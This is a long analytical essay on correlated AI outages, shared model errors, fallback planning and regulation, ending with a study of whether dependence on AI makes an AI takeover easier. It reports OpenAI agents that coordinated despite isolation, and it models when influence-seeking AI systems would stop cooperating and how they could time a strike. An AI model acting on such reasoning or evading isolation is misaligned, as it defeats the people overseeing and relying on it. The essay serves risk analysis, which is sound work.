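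Anthropic's status updates, reproduced in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), show that it had identified the cause of its outage 15 minutes after its first notice. The repair took more than two and a half hours longer.

No company linked its outage to another's, and nobody has confirmed a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* left open whether the overlap was a coincidence or came from a dependency outsiders couldn't see. Many reports attributed the outages to a failure in Azure East US, a region of Microsoft's cloud. But Notebookcheck found no documents to support this, and Microsoft's official history listed no incident in that region on that day.

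A rough calculation suggests that ChatGPT's part in the overlap could have been due to chance. According to Notebookcheck, ChatGPT was unavailable for just under eight hours in 90 days, and Claude's website for about 13. If the two failed independently and at random times, they would be down together for about three minutes in 90 days, or 34 minutes in three years. They would overlap more often if both companies tended to change their systems during American working hours.

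The overlap between the Claude and Grok outages is harder to dismiss as a coincidence. They failed within minutes of each other, and Anthropic rents computing capacity from Grok's owner in the city where Grok's outage began.

### Rivals in the same data centres

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that the deal gave Anthropic more than 220,000 AI chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic was using the site to run Claude for users rather than to train it. A fault there could therefore interrupt the service directly.

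SpaceXAI didn't say which of its Memphis buildings failed on 3 September. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists Anthropic as that site's only user, so a fault confined to Colossus 1 would probably not have stopped Grok. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor as users of a much larger site nearby, so a fault there could have interrupted both Grok and Claude. SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" without naming them, and Anthropic did not say whether its infrastructure issue was connected to Memphis.

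The dependency exists whatever happened that morning. A company that pays for Claude and keeps Grok as a backup has two suppliers, but both may run partly in the same building. In Rausand's terms, the building is a coupling factor.

The data center's owner can also withdraw the capacity on purpose. Musk said he reserved the right to reclaim it if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

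Customers often can't tell which dependencies their suppliers share. During a July 2026 incident that affected 18 components of its services, OpenAI said it was working on a remedy with a "downstream infrastructure provider", BTW Media reported. OpenAI didn't name the provider, so a customer with a second AI supplier couldn't check whether that supplier used the same one.

Services from one company can also fail together because of a fault in that company's own software. OpenAI traced another outage to a single configuration update, which stopped an internal service from retrieving user data. ChatGPT, Codex and the API that other companies' programs use to reach OpenAI's models all had errors, so switching from one of these products to another would not have helped a customer.

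Equipment may be another shared weakness. The power demand of AI data centres swings rapidly, and Malik (2026), in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reported that the swings were wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems far sooner than expected. Worn parts would normally fail at different times in different places. But several data centres could have weak backup batteries and generators for months without much harm, and then all need them on the day a regional grid goes down.

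### Spare computing capacity

An AI company can recover from a failure at one of its sites by moving work to the others. *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that a network problem disrupted two Claude models on 26 and 27 March 2026, and that Anthropic restored them by moving the work to healthy infrastructure. Undamaged regions help in a similar way after a hurricane, except that people have to travel to the damaged area.

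This requires spare capacity, which has been scarce. A supplier that is short of computing power for its own customers can't easily serve a rival's as well. Tom's Hardware described Anthropic's shortage before the Memphis deal as immediate and urgent, and noted that large data centres can take years to build.

Suppose three AI companies are the same size and each uses 80 percent of its capacity. If one fails, the other two can take on half of its work. If two fail, the third can take on only an eighth of theirs. These figures are invented, and they are generous in assuming that customers can switch immediately. They also assume that nobody can use the failed companies' sites. If customers all switch at once, they may also overload the surviving company, turning a common-mode failure into a cascade. OpenAI's explanation of its routing error gives no sign that this happened on 3 September.

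### Different models with the same wrong answers

An outage is easy to notice, but errors shared by several models can go undetected while every service appears to work. Researchers have mainly measured these shared errors by how often two models choose the same wrong answer and how often every model in a group fails on the same question.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On the smaller leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong agreed 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On the larger leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13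 percent by chance.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. A good examiner writes wrong options that look right, and people who failed a question would tend to pick them too. But models also agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

The importance of these factors varied by leaderboard. On the smaller one, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a typical step up in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. On the larger one, a shared company or design added 7 or 8 points, and the same step in accuracy added only about 1. So buying from different companies can reduce shared errors, but how much depends on the models and the test.

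*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often all the models in a group failed on the same problem. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 competition mathematics problems and graded the answers with a program. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. With only 330 problems, the true rate could plausibly be between 3.0 and 8.1 percent.

Chen then used the failures of pairs of models to predict how often all 67 would fail on the same problem. He measured how often both models in each pair were wrong and fitted a standard statistical model to those figures. In a simulation based on that fit, all 67 failed on only 2.3 percent of problems, or about eight of the 330.

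Pairwise failure rates can mislead because they don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three AI models, A, B and C, answer four questions. In the first case, A and B fail on the first question, A and C on the second, B and C on the third, and nobody on the fourth. In the second case, all three fail on the first question, and each then fails alone on one of the others. In both cases, every model fails twice and every pair fails together once. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the second case and never in the first.

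Chen explains the excess with a formula that works like the beta factor for regions:

share of questions that all models fail = π + (1 − π) × αᵐ

Here π is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, α is the chance that a model fails on any other question, and m is the number of models. If π is 5 percent and α is 20 percent, two models both fail on 8.8 percent of questions, and five models all fail on 5.03 percent. Adding models can't reduce the rate of joint failure below 5 percent, just as adding regions to an aid pact doesn't help against a cause that affects all of them.

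How often models all fail together depends heavily on the format of the test. Chen gave 52 models 130 multiple-choice science questions, and at least one model answered each question correctly. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one is likely to guess right. Chen then removed the options from 79 such questions and used a panel of five AI models to grade the written answers. Every model failed the same ten questions. Most real work is more like the written test, since an engineer, for example, usually has to work out a repair without a list of options.

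Eighteen models all failed the same five of 63 hard programming problems. This resembles the mathematics result, though five problems is a small number. Automatic grading can also exaggerate shared failures, because if an answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Chen acknowledges that his grading is sensitive to how the program extracts answers, and the best model scored only 83.6 percent on the mathematics, so the 5.2 percent may include some faults in the test. Even when every model gets a question wrong, the models' answers may differ, so someone who compares them at least has a warning.

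### AI traders in a simulated market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied decisions instead of test answers. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied recent price movements, analysts' opinions, and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. For each model, they worked out how much of its trading the gap explained, then examined the rest. If the unexplained parts of two models' trading rose and fell together, the models were reacting alike to something other than the gap.

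This correlation was higher between more capable models, by either of two general measures. Whether the two models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference. The researchers conclude that spreading work across more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

The evidence for the capability effect is stronger than the evidence that the provider doesn't matter. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs out of 21. An effect of the size Kim and colleagues found could easily go unnoticed in so few pairs. Several of the models were also small and cheap, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends to the most capable ones.

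The researchers use a simple formula to show why correlation matters in a crowd:

variation in the average trade = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

N is the number of traders, σ² measures how much one trader's leftover trades vary, and ρ is the average correlation between traders. Adding traders shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change the second. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such models would cancel only about half of the variation.

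Ross and colleagues then ran simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside simple programs that bought and sold at random. When the copies had accurate information, their similar trades brought the price closer to the asset's true value, and the market did better with more copies.

The results reversed when every model received eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of the random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time.

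The test was harsh because every comment told the traders to use the lower value, while the random traders ignored news and so couldn't be misled. Human traders might also have believed eight analysts who all agreed, but the experiment didn't include any humans for comparison. It does show that many copies of a model can fail together because they read the same false information, even when the computers running them work properly.

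### Why a second supplier may not be a true substitute

Two suppliers can have separate data centres and staff but train their models on much of the same material. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows mathematically why this can produce shared errors. If the training data contain no example of a rare case, every model trained on them may get that case wrong. Retraining on the same data from a different random starting point won't supply the missing example.

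Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 has an unusual but sound source of income. A random sample of 1,000 past applicants has a 37 percent chance of including no such person. If ten banks train their models on the same sample, that is also the chance that all ten models lack an example, in which case all ten may reject the next such applicant. If each bank had its own random sample of 1,000, the chance that all ten lacked an example would be about one in 20,000. A shared sample of 5,000 would also cut the chance, to less than 1 percent.

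Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used 20 models to rank job applicants by their résumés. They assumed that each employer interviewed its top quarter. If 20 employers had chosen independently and at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been rightly rejected as unsuitable for the job. But applying to more employers would have helped a wrongly rejected applicant much less than the number of employers suggests.

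A second model can still help when the first one is wrong. On Chen's mathematics problems, the best model answered 83.6 percent correctly, but for 94.8 percent of them, at least one of the 67 models was right. It is hard to know which model to believe. On a different set of problems, Chen tested four automatic methods of choosing a model for each question, and none did appreciably better than always using the best model. One method used an AI model that had a description of each model's strengths, and it picked the same model every time.

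Voting didn't solve the problem either. Chen found that a majority vote among three models of unequal quality did worse on average than the best of the three alone. Three different models of similar quality did better than three attempts by the best model, but only by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

Using one model to check another has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers and found that the judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves. When a judge had made the same error as the model it was checking, it marked the error as correct. A second model is therefore most useful for detecting problems, because disagreement is stronger evidence that something is wrong than agreement is that everything is right.

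A substitute for an unavailable service needs separate infrastructure and enough spare capacity. To protect against shared errors, it also needs to fail on different questions from the original. A company can ask a supplier where its data centres are, but to find out which errors two models share, it has to test both on its own work.

### Agents that misbehave alike

In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR published an investigation of an incident involving many OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they had communicated and acted together.

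A thousand copies of one agent are less independent than a thousand employees. The copies share their training, and often their instructions and tools, so a situation that leads one to misbehave may lead many to do the same. Hacker and colleagues include coordinated failures of many agents among the systemic risks of AI. Reassigning a task from one copy to another offers little protection, just as Microsoft couldn't restore its email service by moving traffic between servers with the same defect.

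Copying also makes a repair easier to spread. If the developer can find and correct the cause, one new version can replace every copy, just as one repair program could serve every CrowdStrike customer. Until then, it may be safer to turn off all the copies. Customers would then need the same fallbacks as in an ordinary outage, even though the data centres are still working.

### When AI does the repairs

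A storm leaves visiting line crews as capable as they were the day before. An AI failure can remove some of the labour that would repair it, because engineers use AI to find faults and write code. Claude's coding tool and Codex both failed on 3 September, along with the chat services. The recovery-time formula can include this labour:

recovery time = repair work ÷ (work people do + work AI does)

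Suppose a repair requires 1,000 days of skilled work, and 20 engineers with AI tools can do as much as 100 without them. The 20 engineers finish in ten days with the tools, but need 50 days if the tools have failed. These are the same times as for the storm-damaged region with and without its 4,000 visiting crews, although here the number of workers doesn't change.

The companies restored their services within hours on 3 September, so their engineers evidently had what they needed. Recovering from a longer failure could be harder. Just as a grid needs a few black-start stations, an AI company needs some engineers, instructions and tools that work when its own models are down. A rival's model could also help if it is still running and the company is willing to give it access to the code.

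How useful AI help would be depends on the kind of failure. After an outage, any working model can assist. If models share an error, an AI engineer may repeat the mistake that caused the fault, and an AI reviewer may approve it. If agents are misbehaving, their owner has to decide whether to trust similar agents with the repair.

People may also have lost the skills to take over. An employee who checked insurance claims by hand for ten years could probably still do it after a few months of supervising an AI system, but a colleague who joined later may never have learned. Replacing that experience would take longer than it took factories to increase mask production in 2020. The outages of 3 September were far too short to show how much of it had been lost.

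Some places could still help, because AI use varies by country. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than half of the population used AI in some countries by early 2026, while the share was probably below 10 percent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Offices that still work without AI would keep running, with experienced staff. But claims handlers from other countries may not know the local law, language or software, and there may be too few of them to replace the AI in countries that use it heavily.

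### Older models and local models

The simplest fallback is an older model from the same supplier, which can help if a new version is faulty. It did not help Claude's customers on 3 September, because the outage also affected two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, according to the status updates that IsDown reproduced. The old and new models presumably depended on some of the same infrastructure.

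An open-weight model is a more independent choice because anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A hospital that keeps such a model on its own machines can use it when every outside AI service is down, and even without an internet connection if its records are also stored locally. The copy is a reserve, like a disconnected backup, and nobody can withdraw it during an emergency.

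The hospital still needs hardware and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 340 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. That is about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, so a server with eight such chips would need around 10 kilowatts, which a generator can supply. But it could handle only a small fraction of the users that a data centre can. Epoch AI puts the cost of Colossus 1 at $12.9 billion, so a reserve with a tenth of its capacity would cost about $1.3 billion at the same rate. Organisations would therefore have to limit local models to their most urgent work.

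Running a model locally doesn't prevent shared errors. Many of the 67 models Chen tested were open-weight, and they failed on the same 17 problems as the rest. An organisation might reach many models through one intermediary, as Chen did through OpenRouter. That makes switching between models easy, but an outage at the intermediary could cut off all of them at once.

### Going back to manual work

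The CrowdStrike failure is good evidence that manual work can keep essential services going for a few days. It is weaker evidence about AI failures, because the airlines and hospitals still had staff who knew the work and had lost only their usual tools.

Manual work also leaves a backlog. Suppose an insurance office receives 1,000 claims a day and can process 1,100 with AI, but only 200 by hand. After five days without AI, it has 4,000 unprocessed claims. Once the AI returns, the office can clear an extra 100 a day, so it needs 40 days to catch up. If half the staff had never learned to process claims by hand, the office might manage only 100 a day during the outage and would then need 45 days to catch up.

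The difference is only five days because the office is so slow without AI in either case. Trained staff matter much more if the office handles urgent claims first. With 150 urgent claims a day, an office that can process 200 by hand will handle them all, while one that can process 100 will fall behind on the first day.

### What financial regulators require

Financial regulators have some of the most developed rules for keeping services running when a supplier fails. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) explains how these rules apply to AI. British financial firms must identify their important services, decide how much disruption to each they can tolerate, and show that they can stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires firms to test their resilience and control risks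 from technology suppliers.

These rules cover AI even though regulators didn't write them specifically for it. If a bank uses an AI model to check payments for fraud, for example, it has to plan for losing that model. Suppose the bank can tolerate four hours without the checks. The longest outage on 3 September was 23 minutes shorter than that.

A time limit works for outages but can miss errors. Shelby describes a lending model that gradually loses accuracy as a bank takes on a new type of customer. The model still processes every application on time, so the bank's monitoring shows no disruption. Shelby wants firms to check the quality of the decisions as well, and to decide in advance how inaccurate a model can become before the service counts as having failed.

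Firms can't see how many others depend on the same supplier. A 2023 British law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party, under regulators' direct oversight, if its failure could threaten the financial system. Commentators expect large AI and cloud companies to be among those designated. Regulators could then ask a supplier about shared data centres that its customers don't know about. But that information would not create spare capacity or stop two models from failing on the same questions.

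Shelby suspects that many firms have not yet applied the resilience rules to their AI. Typically, one team checks whether a model is fair and accurate while another plans for disruptions, and the two rarely share a list of the systems they cover. So a firm can approve a model as trustworthy and build an important service on it without rehearsing how to keep that service running if the model's supplier fails.

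An exit plan describes how a firm would leave a supplier and carry on with another system or by hand. There is little public evidence that firms have tried such plans for AI, and a requirement to test a plan doesn't show that the plan works. The best evidence about AI fallbacks comes from real outages. Anthropic's move to healthy infrastructure worked in March, but its older models failed along with the new ones in September. Neither outage tested whether customers could manage for weeks without their main supplier.

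Firms could learn more by switching off that supplier for a full working day, with warning, and counting how much urgent work the staff completed. They should also cut off any second supplier that runs in the same data centre. To test for shared errors, they could give both suppliers' models old cases with known outcomes and count how often both got the same case wrong. The experts who investigated the Iberian blackout wanted realistic black-start tests at least every three years. A test of AI fallbacks would go out of date sooner, because AI suppliers change their models much more often than grids change their power stations.

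## Does the loss of outside aid make an AI takeover easier?

Financial firms plan for losing an AI supplier by accident, but people might also have to switch off AI systems that were acting against them. If a society could not manage without those systems, its leaders might hesitate, and the systems might gain control that people could never take back, which would be an AI takeover. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes this from other ways people could lose power to AI, such as a small group using AI to seize power or the world becoming too complex for anyone to steer.

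Some people think a society that depends on AI is easier to take over, and others think societies recover too well for this to matter much. No single author sets out the whole dispute, so the account below combines several authors' arguments and fills in some steps.

1. Essential services, such as electricity and payments, come to depend on AI.
2. Switching the AI off would then cause serious harm, so people hesitate to do it.
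3. AI systems that people hesitate to switch off can take control more easily.
4. Sceptics reply that societies have recovered from wars, epidemics and blackouts, and would recover from losing AI too.
5. If they would, dependence gives AI systems little lasting leverage.
6. The objection to the sceptics is that places the disaster had missed helped those societies recover.
7. A correlated AI failure, or a decision to switch AI off everywhere, could leave no unharmed place to send help.
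8. Past recoveries are therefore poor evidence that a society would recover from losing AI.

Even if the objection succeeds, it only removes a reason to worry less about an AI takeover. Anyone who thinks dependence on outside aid makes a takeover easier still has to show how.

### Who holds which view

The best supported part of the argument is that dependence on AI is growing. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications. They expect AI to replace human labour gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. However,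 the harms they describe are power cuts and water outages, which can happen without any AI system seeking control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also discusses dependence, but doesn't argue that it makes a takeover easier. It argues that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, institutions may gradually stop doing what people want without anyone seizing power, a slow process that the paper contrasts with an abrupt takeover. The paper comes closest to the takeover argument when it says that a company or country that gives up AI will fall behind its competitors. That gives people a reason to hesitate before switching AI off, but it doesn't follow that AI systems would use the hesitation to take control.

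In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) supposes that training will sometimes produce AI systems that seek influence. Early on, such systems behave well, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. But eventually, he writes, society could no longer recover from "a correlated automation failure". The systems would then have more to gain from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. He expects the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery would first become impossible. To avoid it, people would probably have to make a large and perhaps very expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines.

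Christiano made a related point in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast. He said that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other options, and the system could stop them from undoing the change. He does not discuss help between regions in either source, so the link from lost outside aid to takeover is an inference from his remarks.

The sceptical reply is harder to attribute to anyone. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, look like natural sceptics, because they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society, and they see existing institutions as a source of stability. But they also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say that institutions need serious reform. They want society to build resilience, which is different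 from claiming that it already has enough. Some money is now available for this. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to help society become more resilient as AI spreads, according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues, comes closer to saying that people would adapt in time. It argues that people can deal with gradual problems as they emerge, because by then they will understand the problems better and can use powerful AI to help. It says the opposite about takeover, where the danger may become apparent only when it is too late to respond. The claim that recovery would deprive AI systems of their leverage is another reconstruction.

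The critique also finds that the most convincing stories of disempowerment either involve misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend, or leave some people in power. Dependence on AI makes a takeover easier only if some of the AI systems would use that dependence to gain power. A country depends heavily on its electricity grid, for example, but the grid gains no power over the country because it has no goals.

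### How dependence could help a takeover

Dependence on AI might make a takeover easier by making officials more reluctant to switch the AI off. Suppose they suspect, but aren't sure, that the AI systems running essential services are trying to take control. Each day without AI does one unit of harm, and a takeover would do 100. If the society can replace the AI in 10 days, switching it off does 10 units of harm, which is justified if the chance of a takeover is above 10 percent. If replacing it takes 50 days, the chance has to be above 50 percent.

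The storm-damaged region took 10 days to recover with visiting crews and 50 days without them. If outside aid makes the same difference to a society that has lost its AI, officials who can't count on aid will wait for much stronger evidence before they act. That delay would give any AI systems seeking control more time.

The result depends heavily on the invented figure of 100, and many people would consider an irreversible takeover far worse than that. If a takeover did 10,000 units of harm, officials should switch the AI off at a 0.1 percent chance of takeover with outside aid and a 0.5 percent chance without it, so a faint suspicion would be enough in either case. Dependence protects the AI systems mainly when officials doubt that a takeover is possible, or when they care more about this month's power cuts than about a danger they can't see.

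Dependence could also change what the AI systems themselves do, which is Christiano's concern. A simple version of his reasoning is that an influence-seeking system gains by misbehaving if

(1 − q) × G > B

where q is the chance that people recover and remove the system, G is what the system gains if they don't, and B is what it can expect if it keeps behaving well. If B is a fifth of G, misbehaving pays once q falls below 80 percent. Outside aid raises q, because people who have recovered their power and water are in a better position to hunt down the cause. Losing outside aid could therefore turn a system that had been behaving well into one that doesn't, even though the system itself hasn't changed.

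The formula assumes that some AI systems want influence and can weigh their chances of getting it. Christiano finds it very plausible that ordinary training would produce such systems, but he says he doesn't know how often. If training never produces them, the formula doesn't apply, however dependent the society becomes.

Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications, so it depends on the same infrastructure that is coming to depend on it. Hospitals can go back to paper records in a blackout, but data centres stop without power. AI systems would therefore have little to gain from a collapse that took the grid down for long, which limits how far they could use the threat of a general collapse. They would still have the same leverage from officials' reluctance to switch them off, because everything keeps running in that case.

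### How far the rest of the country carried past recoveries

Some bombed cities have made striking recoveries. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) studied whether a huge temporary shock, the Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War, permanently changed the relative sizes of Japanese cities. The bombing destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 cities, but the typical city regained its former size relative to the others within about 15 years.

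The bombed cities' recovery counts somewhat against the objection that recovery needs unharmed helpers. Most of the bombs fell within a few months, so dozens of cities needed rebuilding at once and could give each other little help. Davis and Weinstein also controlled for government spending on reconstruction and still found that the cities recovered.

But the cities also had help that a measure of reconstruction spending doesn't capture. Much of rural Japan was physically intact, and it grew food and housed millions of people who had fled the bombing. Many of them later went back, and their return was a large part of the cities' population recovery. After the surrender, the United States also shipped in food.

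Another limitation of the measure matters more for a correlated failure. Davis and Weinstein tracked each city's size relative to the rest, so their method would have detected no shock if every city in Japan had lost 30 percent of its people on the same day. The study shows that damaged places can regain their position within a country, but not how a country recovers when every part of it is equally damaged. Its fifteen-year timescale is also far too long to show whether a water plant would still be running after three weeks.

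Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) explain in *Synchronous failure* why future crises may leave fewer places unharmed. They point to the growing scale of human activity, faster and denser connections between societies, and the spread of similar technologies and practices. The connections let a failure spread from one place to the next, and the similarity is what Rausand calls a coupling factor. Their main examples are the financial, energy and food crises of 2008 and 2009. Those crises reached most of the world economy and it still recovered, so a crisis that affects nearly everyone need not be permanent. However, factories, farms and power stations kept working throughout, and governments could borrow.

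Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) consider much worse disasters in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets humanity survive a global one. Extinction requires all of them to fail:

chance of extinction = chance that prevention fails × chance that response then fails × chance that resilience then fails

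Outside aid helps only while some places remain unharmed. Once a catastrophe is fully global, the resilience layer can't include such aid, and each region has to survive on what it already has.

The same multiplication can be applied to takeover, though the paper is about extinction. Suppose prevention fails 10 percent of the time, response 20 percent and resilience 5 percent, so that all three fail 0.1 percent of the time. Now suppose the society uses AI both to respond to emergencies and to run the services that would keep people alive. If that AI fails, the failure rates for response and resilience might rise to 80 and 50 percent. The chance that all three fail is then 4 percent, 40 times as high, even though prevention is no worse. Similarly, Dung and Mai (2025) argue that combining techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm helps only to the extent that the techniques don't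 all fail under the same conditions.

A society could also lose outside aid gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by a very powerful AI with a series of smaller disruptions, such as cyberattacks, false information that destroys public trust, and job losses. In the second scenario, the disruptions gradually weaken society until a modest shock sets off a collapse it can't recover from. This is a collapse rather than a takeover, but if this account is right, the regions that would normally send aid may have used up their reserves and goodwill on earlier disruptions before the last shock.

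Small failures can also help, since people learn from them. Christiano worries that if people are good at catching minor AI failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to prepare. Whether a series of small failures leaves a society weaker or better prepared probably depends on whether it has time to restock and repair between them.

The objection to the sceptics therefore holds up reasonably well. The recoveries they could cite had an intact countryside, working factories or a foreign supplier to draw on, so they don't show that a society with none of these could recover, or that it would fail.

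### Reasons to expect recovery anyway

An AI failure need not destroy anything physical. If every AI system stopped tonight, power stations, farms and hospitals would still be there tomorrow, and nobody would be ill or homeless because of it. In this respect, society would start from a far better position than a bombed city. After the CrowdStrike crash, employees could repair their machines by hand because nothing else was broken. This argument is weaker if automated systems damage equipment as they fail, and Christiano expects much visible destruction in his scenario.

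AI adoption is also uneven. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that in areas where mistakes can kill, adoption lags decades behind invention. If so, many essential services will still have people who can run them. Pendleton and colleagues, writing 20 months later, say that critical infrastructure increasingly relies on AI for its core operations, so the lag may be shorter, at least in the United States. Both could be partly right, because a utility may adopt AI more quickly for forecasting demand than for operating valves.

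Even a few regions that had not come to depend on AI would help. In the earlier example, each of ten regions has 1,000 crews and, if it is struck, 50,000 crew-days of work to do. If all ten lose their AI, each needs 50 days. If two are unaffected and send all their crews, the other eight get 250 extra crews each and need 40 days. If five are unaffected and do the same, the other five need only 25 days. Two unaffected regions therefore make a modest difference, but a world in which half the regions can still work without AI is much safer. The example assumes that the visiting crews know how to do the work, and crews from a region that never automated its grid may not understand an automated one.

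Repairs that can be copied, like the one for the CrowdStrike crash, don't run out. For this kind of aid, it hardly matters that the neighbours are in trouble too, as long as one team somewhere can find a fix and the means of sending it still work.

New production can also replace aid. Chinese factories increased their mask output tenfold in about two months, when there were few masks to borrow. After an AI failure, the equivalent would be bringing back retired staff, training new ones and reviving older software. People might do some of this quickly, particularly for tasks that AI had taken over only recently.

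People who switch AI off on purpose also have the advantage of choosing the order. In the ten-region example, they could switch off two regions at a time while the other eight send help. Each pair recovers in ten days, so all ten regions are finished in 50. Recovery would also take 50 days if they switched everything off on the first day, but with a staggered shutdown no region goes without its services for more than ten days. However, the last two regions keep running the suspect systems for 40 days. That may be acceptable if the fault is slow or limited to one model, but not if a takeover is already under way.

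### If the cause is intelligent

Much of the outside aid in earlier disasters was possible because the disasters happened to hit regions at different times or with different severity. The first wave of COVID-19 peaked in Italy after it had peaked in China, and California expected its surge later than New York's. Solar storms usually weaken towards the equator, and a hurricane damages only the areas in its path. AI systems that were trying to take control and prevent recovery would have no reason to leave some regions unharmed or to attack regions one at a time.

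Planners normally judge a reserve by how often it is large enough, which can be misleading when the cause of a failure is intelligent. Suppose a group of regions has enough spare capacity in every week of the year but one. A failure at a random time has about a 2 percent chance of falling in that week. An AI that could recognise the bad week could wait for it, so the regions would be only as safe as they are at their weakest. In Christiano's account, the AI systems don't need to plan this. If influence-seeking systems cooperate for as long as society could recover, they will stop cooperating when it can't, which is likely to be during some other disaster.

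Copying the same fix to every region is less reliable when a hostile AI is causing the failures. CrowdStrike's replacement file worked everywhere because the fault stayed the same while people repaired it. A hostile AI can respond to the repair, and the people making the repair may be relying on AI tools they also have reason to distrust.

Waiting is risky for the AI systems too, though. Developers replace their models often, so a system that waits may no longer exist when it has the chance to act, and it might be caught before then. Many systems would also have to act together, or at least at the same time, for the failure to reach every region. The OpenAI agents that METR investigated communicated when they were supposed to be isolated, so small-scale coordination is possible, but people discovered it.

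Dependence on AI makes the most difference to a takeover at intermediate levels of capability, where AI systems would lose an open contest with people but people rely on them too much to start one. A system that could overcome all human resistance by force or cunning would not need people to depend on it. A weak system could not take over even a society that depended on it completely, because people could take their time replacing it.

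### How long people can wait

A society can withstand switching AI off if it can replace the AI, or learn to manage without it, before something essential runs out. The table, in which all figures are invented, compares a 10-day recovery with outside aid to a 50-day recovery without it, for services that can hold out for different lengths of time.

| How long the service can hold out | With outside aid | Without outside aid |
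|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Serious harm | Serious harm |
| 20 days | Recovers in time | Serious harm |
| 60 days | Recovers in time | Recovers in time |

The loss of outside aid makes an AI takeover easier only where essential services can hold out for longer than an aided recovery takes but not as long as an unaided one. A service that can last 20 days, for example, would recover in time with aid but fail without it. A service that fails after five days gives AI systems leverage even if every neighbour is willing to help, because help arrives too late. One that can last 60 days gives them little leverage, because it can recover alone.

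Nobody knows how many services are in that position. AI outages so far have lasted hours, and few organisations have tried to run essential work without AI for weeks. Recovery without outside aid could take anywhere from days, if staff still do part of the work by hand, to years, if an organisation has to train people from scratch.

That time will probably get longer. Suppose 8 percent of the people who can do a job without AI leave each year, and nobody trains replacements. After ten years 43 percent of them remain, and a recovery that would once have taken 50 days takes about 115. People using the service wouldn't notice this loss, and the service might well become cheaper and better.

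If Kapoor and colleagues are right that people and organisations set the pace of AI adoption, essential services will take years to become fully dependent on AI, which leaves time to prepare. Once services are dependent, however, the same slowness could hinder recovery. An organisation that took ten years to redesign its work around AI may also be slow to redesign it again without AI, and it would have to do so in an emergency.

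This is a reason to act early. Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards in place before it becomes too difficult and expensive to reverse course, and note that prominent AI laboratories have themselves called for slowing development of their most advanced models. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Extra time helps only if people use it to shorten the recovery or extend how long services can hold out.

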